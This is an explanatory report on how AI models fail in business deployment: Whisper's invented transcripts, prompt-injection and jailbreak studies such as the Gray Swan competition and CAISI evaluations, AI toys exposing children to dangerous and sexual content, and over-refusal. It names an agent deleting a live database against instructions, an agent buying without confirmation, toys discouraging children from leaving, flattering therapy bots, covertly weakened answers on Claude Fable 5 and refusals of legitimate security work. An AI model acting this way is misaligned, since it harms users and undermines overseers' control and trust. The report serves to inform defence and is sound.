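Nabla required clinicians to review each note, but it erased the original recordings, citing data safety. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters. Nabla said it found mistakes through clinicians' edits and comments, according to *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* (Healthcare IT News). That method would miss any fabricated text that a busy doctor had approved.

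Researchers have since found ways to reduce how often Whisper invents text when no one is speaking. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes a modified version that cut these inventions by more than 80% without making speech recognition worse. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran. This cut the rate at which the large version produced text on recordings without speech from 86.88% to 27.33%. The small version's rate was 72.63% before adjustment, so a buyer who chose the large version for its accuracy would have got more invented text during silences.

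Whisper remains in wide use, and developers have trained other speech models on its transcripts. OpenAI recommends against high-risk uses, but some buyers see a milder warning. The catalogue page for Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large*, updated in April 2025, advises only "caution" in such settings.

Transcription errors were still reaching medical records in 2026. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August England's patient watchdog warned about AI scribes, tools that write up consultations. One test result had read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had the condition. Another scribe recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor hadn't prescribed or discussed. Health services in England use 27 different scribes, and Stanciuc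 does not name the models behind the faulty notes, so it is unclear from these cases whether a better model would have prevented the errors.

### When a model is more capable than the task needs

A business can also buy more capability than it needs. For a chatbot that only answers questions, this mostly wastes money. For an agent, it could also increase the damage from a mistake, because a strong agent that misunderstands an instruction may finish the wrong task, while a weak one will often get stuck. Under the same assumptions as the earlier 50-step example, the agent with 99% reliability per step would complete a mistaken 50-step plan about 60% of the time, compared with about 22% for the agent with 97% reliability.

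Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents of agents going wrong. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither incident shows that a weaker model would have been safer. Deleting a database can take a single command, which a fairly weak model could also issue.

One simulation suggests that stronger models break rules less often. Agents handled customer service for an airline and could change bookings and issue refunds, and the most capable model from each company followed the rules best. This evidence is limited because the simulation had only 26 tasks and an AI judge decided what counted as a violation. It also didn't test whether a stronger agent would be better at getting around restrictions on its access, the risk from extra ability that would worry a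 business most.

On this evidence, choosing a weaker model to limit the damage seems unwise, because the model would probably make more everyday mistakes and the benefit is uncertain. Restricting what the agent can access addresses the danger more directly. The clinic's booking agent needs to be able to move appointments, but it doesn't need to be able to delete patient records.

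## What goes wrong when safeguards are weaker than the deployment needs?

Suppose the clinic first uses its model to help receptionists draft letters. Only staff type into it, and it reads only the clinic's own files. The receptionists have little reason to trick it, and the clinic can discipline anyone who does. A model with weak safeguards could do this job well for years.

Then the clinic puts the same model on its website and connects it to the inbox. Strangers can now write to it, and some of them will want it to misbehave. One might type a jailbreak into the chatbot, and another might send the clinic an email containing instructions meant for the model. If the model follows the emailed instructions, the sender has hijacked it. Security researchers usually call this "indirect prompt injection".

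A staff-only tool can still be hijacked if it summarises incoming email. A business therefore needs to ask who writes the material its model reads, as well as who types into it.

### When the user is the attacker

People jailbreak chatbots out of curiosity, to embarrass a company, or to get help with a crime. If a jailbroken chatbot writes a phishing email, the loss falls on the people tricked into giving away passwords or money. The business running the chatbot might get bad publicity or lose its account with the model's developer.

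A business has more at stake when its chatbot can look things up. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public contest to break AI agents, shows a user getting an assistant to retrieve and disclose another patient's medical records. A clinic where this happened would have to explain a privacy breach affecting someone who took no part in the conversation.

How well a model resists harmful requests also depends on the instructions it runs with. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its chatbot, claude.ai, than through the API, the service that businesses build on. The model runs with standing safety instructions on claude.ai, but Anthropic tested it without instructions on the API. A business that tries out the chatbot and then builds on the API could get weaker protection than it saw. However, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 did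 better on the API in a test of long conversations designed to extract help with election manipulation. It behaved properly throughout 93% of the conversations on the API, compared with 87% on claude.ai.

### When the attacker writes what the agent reads

A hijacked agent usually harms its own user or the business that runs it. The user may not find out, because people tend to read an agent's final reply and not the long record of its actions.

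Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, studied attacks that had to stay hidden from the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees an ordinary list of emails and misses the deadline.

In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

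An attacker can try repeatedly, which makes both rates more serious than they look. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With ten attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once about 5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and about 59% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Real attackers would usually find these attacks harder. The participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas an outsider would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn. A few skilled participants also strongly influenced the results. Several of the researchers work for companies whose models were tested, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, although the organisers hid the models'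 names from the participants.

After the competition, the researchers tried a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack developed for a much better defended model could therefore also work on a clinic's weakly defended one.

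General ability was a poor guide to how well a model resisted hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but participants hijacked Gemini in 8.5% of attempts and Kimi in 4.8%. Across all 13 models, higher science scores went with slightly lower hijacking rates (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance.

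The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre, helped to analyse the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such comparisons as a way for users to learn about models' risks before choosing one for an agent. CAISI has also published its own evaluations of individual models, most of them Chinese.

### DeepSeek in 2025

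In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It built agents on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, and tried to hijack them. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, these agents were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

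A buyer can't tell from a ratio alone how often an agent will fail, and 12 times a tiny risk could still be acceptable. The jailbreak results are easier to interpret because they are rates. When CAISI added a well-known jailbreak to plainly harmful requests, R1-0528 went along with 94% of them, while the US models it was compared with went along with only 8%. No plausible objection to the method would explain a gap that large, and a business offering R1-0528 to the public would have needed to assume that almost anyone could get around its refusals.

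CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions, and DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. This would hardly affect a booking agent, but it could make a news summariser or history tutor unreliable.

The problem can also depend on the language. When CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A publisher that tested the model only in English before launching a Chinese edition would have missed most of the bias.

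### GLM-5.2 in 2026

Less than a year later, another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did much better on some of the same kinds of test. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June.

To test for hijacking, CAISI put each model in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. It used a preliminary round to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model, then used those in the real test. None of these succeeded against GLM-5.2.

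Attackers can also invent new attacks, and CAISI had already seen how much this matters with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An updated version of that model resisted known attacks far better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded much more often when testers designed them specifically for it. CAISI therefore also tested GLM-5.2 with an automated attacker that kept searching for an attack that worked. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. This evidence is fairly thin because this part of the test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

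GLM-5.2's handling of hacking requests depended on how the request looked. CAISI sent it 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, it never refused. Its safeguards seem to respond mainly to openly stated bad intentions, which a competent criminal would leave out. (A security company testing its own systems might well prefer a model that does this work.)

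Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also had safeguards that did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks on a company network, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded how fully each model complied and did not check whether the answers were correct.

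A single verdict on GLM-5.2's safety would therefore be misleading. The model looks like one of the better open-weight choices for an agent that reads the clinic's email, but the exploit results would be much more worrying for a company that lets the public run coding agents on its platform.

A buyer also cannot safely judge a model by its country or licence. GLM-5.2 and R1-0528 are both Chinese and open-weight, but CAISI reached very different conclusions about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is American and closed, was the most vulnerable model in Gray Swan's competition. Its overall attack success rate was partly due to tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, which Kimi K2 and two other models did not attempt, but it would have come last without those tasks too. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, was vulnerable to 16% of the selected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini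 2.5 Pro.

These labels are somewhat informative, since the open-weight models in the competition were generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, even if it tested well, and fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. But removing refusals requires access to the model's parameters, which a patient using the clinic's chatbot doesn't have. The danger from removed refusals is mainly to the wider public, from people who run their own copies.

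### What CAISI's set-up means for a buyer

CAISI ran the US models in two configurations for the GLM-5.2 assessment. To measure their abilities, it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off, so that filters would not hide what the models could do. To measure safeguards and resistance to hijacking, it used the US models as the public gets them, with any filters their developers had set up. Every model kept its trained refusals throughout.

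CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. In 2025 it had also tested DeepSeek's models from downloaded parameters rather than through the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

The safeguard results therefore compare a US model with its filters to a Chinese model without any. That is a fair comparison for a clinic deciding whether to rent Claude or run GLM-5.2 on its own machines without filters. It is less useful to a clinic that would add its own filters or rent GLM-5.2 from a host that runs some. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service or another host might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

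Filters can greatly reduce successful attacks. Attackers hijacked a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. A buyer can't tell from a comparison like CAISI's how much of the American models' advantage comes from training and how much from filters, and would need to know this before moving a model to a service that lacks those filters.

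A security company that picks GPT-5.5 for its hacking score may find that the version on sale blocks some of the same work, because the model was scored with its filters off. CAISI and its British counterpart also switched off the US models' filters for the Kimi K3 assessment. That assessment shows that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed exploit work, but it doesn't show how often the US models on sale would have refused.

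### How far to trust the agency

The DeepSeek evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and to look for security flaws and foreign influence in "adversary" AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

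CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Lutnick renamed it and said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (MeriTalk). Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation, and found it somewhat contradictory to promise both national security standards and freedom from the limits they impose. The centre has since changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing. An agency whose job is to promote American AI has an obvious interest in how American models compare with Chinese ones.

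Some comparisons in CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek are open to challenge. CAISI said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable US ones. It based this on comparing DeepSeek V3.1 with a smaller US model and acknowledged the comparison's limits, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The political test counted only Chinese Communist Party narratives, so it could not show whether US models had other political slants.

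However, CAISI has also published results that don't suit the politics. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. The good hijacking results for GLM-5.2 are another example. For the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which made it harder to pick ones that favoured American models. A buyer can reasonably use CAISI's measurements while ignoring the slogans attached to them, and should give most weight to the large gaps.

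### Does a larger model resist better?

Many businesses lean towards smaller models to save money, so it matters whether these are also easier to misuse. In *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) sent 70 models 509 harmful programming requests, such as writing malware or helping to break copy protection. They trained a classifier on 1,000 hand-labelled replies and used it to sort the rest into refusals, harmless replies, answers with a warning, and plain harmful answers.

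Larger models gave fewer harmful answers, but size accounted for only about 7% of the variation between models (correlation −0.27). Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests that a developer's training choices matter more than size. The three models specialised for programming were no safer than the general ones. Most fine-tuned versions gave more harmful answers than the originals, in several cases because their makers had deliberately trained them without refusals.

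These models are now several generations old. The researchers also excluded models that cost more than $1.60 per million tokens and could not include models of undisclosed size in the correlation, so the study provides little evidence about the most expensive tiers.

Newer tests by Anthropic (2026) allow a comparison of models within one developer's range. They used 61 harmful coding requests, each repeated ten times, and 112 harmful tasks for an agent operating a computer.

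| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

The small Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more often than the much more capable Opus 5.5 in both tests. The difference on coding is about two of the 61 requests, which is too small to call Haiku safer, but there is no sign that buyers who choose Haiku get fewer refusals. The gap in refusal rates between the old and new versions of Haiku is far larger than any gap between the current tiers.

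Newer models aren't always better, however. Mythos 5.1 ranked first in the table, but in a separate test it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

Model tier made more difference to hijacking. On a benchmark from Gray Swan and the British and American testing institutes, an attacker had a 7.1% chance of hijacking Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts, compared with 1.0% for Opus 5.5 and 83.2% for the older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra protections in its products.

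In Gray Swan's public competition, by contrast, only 1.3% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 succeeded. By the formula above, at least one of 15 attempts at that rate would succeed about 18% of the time, compared with 83.2% on the benchmark. The benchmark's attacks must be much stronger than the average attempt by a member of the public. A clinic that compared one vendor's competition result with another's benchmark result could easily choose the weaker model.

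The competition showed the same order within the Claude range, with 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside content showed the opposite order. Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the top tier, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that paying for the top tier buys more protection.

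Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. The two figures come from different sets of attacks, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, a business that tested only the chat window would have learned little about how Sol behaves when it reads someone else's document.

### The same model on different surfaces

A model that is almost impossible to hijack in one kind of work can be fairly easy to hijack in another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 failed when it worked as a coding agent. When it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

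Results have improved quickly since then. Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also notes OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2%, even assuming the test scenarios resemble the ones a business will face.

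How often attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 depended on the type of work. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 0.2% of the time when the model was coding, 4.0% when it used software tools directly, and 24.4% when it operated a computer through its screen.

The clinic's booking agent could work in either of the last two ways, by clicking through the booking website as a receptionist would or by sending requests straight to the booking system. If Anthropic's test is a reasonable guide, the direct connection would cut the risk of hijacking about sixfold. That is nearly as large a reduction as moving from Haiku to Opus gives overall, and the clinic could keep the cheaper model.

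## What goes wrong when a model's safety training was meant for other users?

A model can give a harmful answer even when nobody is trying to trick it. During safety training, a developer decides what a good answer to a sensitive question looks like, and that depends on who is asking. Developers of general assistants mostly have adults in mind. An adult who asks where the knives are is probably cooking, so a good answer says which drawer to open. A model trained with adults in mind could give the same answer to a four-year-old, who should be told to fetch a grown-up.

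Unless the business adds information about its users, the model receives only their words, so it may well help both a cook and a child who make the same request. A clinic's chatbot has the same problem, because someone who is thinking about suicide may ask about a medicine in the same words as a careful parent.

### A teddy bear built on GPT-4o

The best-documented case involves toys. The research arm of the American consumer group PIRG bought four toys that let children talk to a commercial chatbot (*Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One couldn't stay online long enough to test. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous household objects and about subjects such as sex, drugs and violence, both in short exchanges and in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

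| Toy | Model behind it | Questions about dangerous objects | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a bear from FoloToy | GPT-4o by default; owners could select others | Gave locations for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed explicit sexual topics |
| Grok, a rocket from Curio | Unclear; Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI and Perplexity | Refused most, but gave a location for plastic bags | Kept refusing off-limits topics |
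| Miko 3, a robot from Miko | Unclear; a Google case study suggests Gemini helps with safeguards | Refused most, but gave locations for plastic bags and matches | Remembered a few messages at most |

(Curio's Grok has nothing to do with the xAI model of the same name.)

FoloToy gave no age range for Kumma, its $99 toy bear, and no way to enter a child's age, whereas the researchers could set the other two toys for a five-year-old. When they asked Kumma where to find knives while it was running GPT-4o, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and advised getting an adult's help. When they switched it to Mistral Large, a model from a different developer, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

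Kumma was running on GPT-4o during the sexual conversations. In one, a researcher talked about the cartoon Peppa Pig and ideas for a date, then brought up "kink". Kumma replied about communication, trust and consent, and asked what the researcher thought made a relationship special. Much of that reply would seem sensible as advice to an adult, and the researcher got it without a jailbreak.

The audience explains only part of the failure, however. In longer conversations, Kumma became more graphic and introduced sexual role-play between teachers and students, and between parents and children. That would also alarm many businesses whose customers are all adults.

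The researchers were adults who persistently steered some of these conversations, and they acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys' answers to the same question also varied. Murray and colleagues present their results as a sample of what the toys can produce, so we can't use them to estimate how often a child would hear something like this.

If Curio's rocket was running on an OpenAI model, as the privacy policy hints, then Curio got much safer behaviour than FoloToy did from the same supplier.

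### Why longer conversations go wrong

All three toys tended to dodge questions about sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation, although Kumma often gave some information first. OpenAI had admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards are less reliable in long interactions and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

One likely reason is that a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. At the start, the toy maker's instructions may be most of that text. Half an hour later they are a small part of it, and much of the rest is the model's own earlier replies. If one of those was a little too frank, a slightly franker one is a natural continuation. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar effect in arithmetic, where earlier mistakes led to new ones. Nobody has shown that this happened in Kumma, though.

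The way a conversation develops matters as well as its length. A user can approach a forbidden topic in small steps, none of them much worse than the last. Jamil and Schmitt's scripted patients needed only three messages to get unsafe guidance from models that had at first answered safely.

PIRG's longer conversations also tended to be more explicit, so they can't show whether length or explicit content caused the failures. Researchers could separate the two by asking a toy the same question at the start of a conversation, after half an hour of harmless chat, and after half an hour of gradual escalation.

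If conversation length is the main problem, a business can restart the conversation every so often. If the main problem is gradual escalation, the business needs a filter that looks at the whole conversation, because each message may seem harmless by itself.

Miko 3 already had a crude version of the restart. When a researcher told it his favourite colour was blue and then asked what the colour was, it couldn't tell him. Murray and colleagues note that this forgetting made the toy less engaging but left fewer ways for inappropriate topics to come up. The clinic couldn't copy the idea as easily, because a chatbot that forgot a feverish baby's age would be dangerous.

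### FoloToy loses its supplier

*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating OpenAI's policies a day after PIRG published its findings. Combs (2025) reports that FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma bear, carried out an internal safety audit, and then made changes. By mid-December Kumma was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kink.

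The episode took about a month. FoloToy could presumably have done much of this work before it sold the bear, since the researchers found the problems just by talking to it.

### How easily a toy maker can sign up

PIRG then posed as a toy maker and tried to get access to models from five developers, reporting the results in March 2026. According to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, it used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", so the developers could tell what kind of business it was.

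Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors.

PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on each of three platforms, including Anthropic's, in less than 15 minutes each, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026). Anthropic's question therefore didn't stop PIRG from building the bear. The question may still be useful, because it helps Anthropic identify toy makers to watch if they answer honestly and gives it an easy reason to cut off any that lie.

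PIRG's test bear was also far from a real product, and no children ever talked to it. A developer that asks nothing at sign-up might still notice thousands of childish conversations passing through its service later, but this test couldn't show whether a developer would.

PIRG argues that toy makers benefit from a gap in the rules. Developers forbid young children to use their chatbots, but often place no similar restriction on companies that build products for them. OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. Yet the usage policies OpenAI cited require companies to keep minors safe, which would make little sense if companies could never build anything for minors.

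### Better and worse toys in 2026

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its next report, in November 2026. Two of them failed much as Kumma had a year earlier, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, gave researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, explained where to find bleach, batteries and knives. Both toys gave sexually explicit answers, and their safeguards became less reliable as conversations went on.

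PIRG had already found the bunny giving explicit answers in 2025. Alilo said then that it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review". The new report concluded that whatever Alilo did had not been enough.

Kumma did much better this time and cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. Miko 3 had also improved. Giella (2026) writes in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that researchers found the toy less likely than before to protest when they ended a conversation.

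Daily Voice doesn't name the models behind the panda or the bunny, and parents often struggle to find out which model a toy uses. In 2025 Murray and colleagues learned of Curio's links to OpenAI and Perplexity only from the small print. Senator Marsha Blackburn resorted to asking a toy maker by letter which AI models its products used.

Age labels don't help much either. In November, child safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, many of them promoted for three-year-olds but with age settings of 16 to 18. The seller can point to the label if something goes wrong, but toddlers will still be talking to the toy.

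Whether a toy is judged safe also depends on what the tester counts as harm. Miko told Giella that PIRG's 2026 report had credited its platform with the most consistent safeguards. In January, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies young people's use of technology, had assessed Miko 3 and two other toys and rated the risk of AI toys "unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children, but it was also worried about privacy and about young children becoming attached to a machine. Klein's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that the non-profit advises parents to keep these toys away from children under five.

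Attachment is one mismatch problem that a filter for sexual content and knives would miss. An always available, agreeable assistant suits most adults fairly well, but in a toy, the same manner can lead a small child to trust it as a friend. Two of the three toys that PIRG tested in 2025 sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving. No refusal test would have caught this, since nobody had asked for anything harmful.

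### People in distress

Agreeable replies can also be risky for people with mental health problems. In January 2026 PIRG and the Consumer Federation of America reported on five chatbots that played therapists on Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. When testers presented themselves as users with mental health concerns, several of the chatbots encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals and gave advice that could mislead or harm. One tester found them excessively flattering (Consumer Federation of America, *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots*, 2026).

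A chatbot that agrees too readily does little harm to someone choosing a restaurant, but if it agrees with someone who has begun to distrust their psychiatrist, they could lose the one person who would notice them getting worse.

Five characters on one platform are weak evidence about mental health chatbots in general. Without a comparison, we also can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the underlying model and how much from the instructions to act as a therapist. Jamil and Schmitt's tests are stronger evidence that models handle vulnerable users poorly, because they used the same conversations for every model, but those conversations were about physical illness.

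The most serious cases involve general chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his family is suing OpenAI. Murray and colleagues cite the case as an example of safeguards weakening over time.

A business can receive such messages even if it doesn't advertise mental health support. Some people who write to the clinic about a rash or a prescription will be in crisis, and the clinic needs to know in advance how its model will reply to them.

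### Who should have prevented it?

In its reply to PIRG, OpenAI placed most of the responsibility on the toy maker. Its usage policies require companies to "keep minors safe" and prohibit exposing them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI added that it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. By this account, FoloToy picked a model that wasn't meant for small children, failed to make it suitable, and lost its access as a result. In March 2026 two American senators also focused on the toy companies, asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether they were deceptively marketing age-inappropriate toys (Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026).

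PIRG also holds the developers responsible. Its lead researcher, R.J. Cross, said that some AI companies say their chatbots aren't for kids but "leave it up to unvetted third parties to make it safe". PIRG's president, Faye Park (2026), likewise complained in an email to supporters that developers outsource child safety to companies "we know nothing about".

For this bear, the case against FoloToy is strong. The company knew children would use the product, and it controlled the instructions, filters and choice of model. Curio and Miko had done better, and FoloToy itself improved the bear within weeks once it had to.

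But a developer is better placed to prevent the next case, because it may supply dozens of toy makers and can set the same conditions for all of them. OpenAI said it was monitoring for violations, yet it suspended FoloToy only after a consumer group published the transcripts. Either the monitoring missed the bear or nobody acted on what it found. A developer could ask for test results before a children's product goes on sale. That would be a much better check than a question on a sign-up form.

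Even strict developers couldn't close the gap by themselves, because a toy maker that loses access to one model can switch to another. If it downloads an open-weight model, it may not have to sign up with the developer at all, so someone would still have to check the toy.

### Shops and lawmakers step in

*AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys that PIRG had flagged. By early December, Amazon had removed many more and was requiring any brand to get approval before selling AI toys. The toys it removed included some from Alilo and GoLabs, and some from Miko and Curio, which were two of the better performers in PIRG's tests.

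California had already gone further with Senate Bill 867, which became law in September 2026 and bans the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot. The ban covers toys for children under 16 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, Giella reports. It expires on January 1, 2031, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867*. An earlier version would have covered toys for anyone under 18. Under that version, people harmed by a violation could sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

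CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) summarizes the law as applying to chatbots that give human-like answers and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. A company might argue that the ban doesn't cover a toy that forgets each conversation.

New York has passed a similar five-year ban, starting February 22, 2027, on certain AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under.

In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Hinduja (2026) objected to the California bill before it passed. Researchers know very little about how children use these toys, and Hinduja expects that they will know no more in 2031 if the toys are banned. Hinduja argues that scrutiny works better than a ban, and points to Kumma, which its maker withdrew and audited after PIRG exposed it.

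Kumma supports that argument, but Alilo's bunny went through similar publicity and failed again a year later. FoloToy had also lost its supplier, which may have influenced the company more than the headlines did. Scrutiny seems to work when someone can penalize the company and then tests again, and so far a consumer group with a budget for a handful of toys a year has done much of that work. A temporary ban protects children from toys that nobody has tested yet. It also keeps better toys off the shelves, and it doesn't protect children who talk to the same models on a parent's phone.

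## What goes wrong when a model refuses legitimate work?

A model can also be too cautious when it has no information about who is asking. A pharmacist checking a prescription may ask how much of a drug would kill an adult and get no answer, because someone considering suicide might ask a similar question.

Over-refusal is a particular problem in security work, where defenders have to talk about attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American contest in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused or vaguely answered 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest.

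Single words were only part of the reason for the refusals. A classifier that used the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals well, scoring 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used only the presence of attack terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. A defender who replaces "exploit" with a softer word may therefore still get a refusal.

Saying that you are authorised can also make a refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned their authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. The students may have mentioned it mainly when they were asking for something risky. But removing these claims lowered the refusal rate to 13.7%, so the claims themselves probably contributed too. Attackers often claim to be authorised, and a model can't check whether the claim is true.

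### Refusals, blocks and partial answers

A model refuses by writing an ordinary reply, such as "I can't help with that." A business needs to handle refusals differently from blocks, which come from a filter around the model.

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company's service reports a filter block as a successful response, with a code showing that the filter declined the request and often no text. If a clinic's software checks only for error messages, it will treat the job as done and show the patient a blank reply. A filter can also stop a reply partway through. Anthropic tells businesses to discard the unfinished text, which is sensible because a partial list of drug interactions can look complete.

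Partial answers are the hardest kind of refusal to notice. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system quietly weakened its answers to requests about building advanced AI models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and agreed to make the limits visible after researchers protested. Until then, users who received a weakened answer had no reason to try another model.

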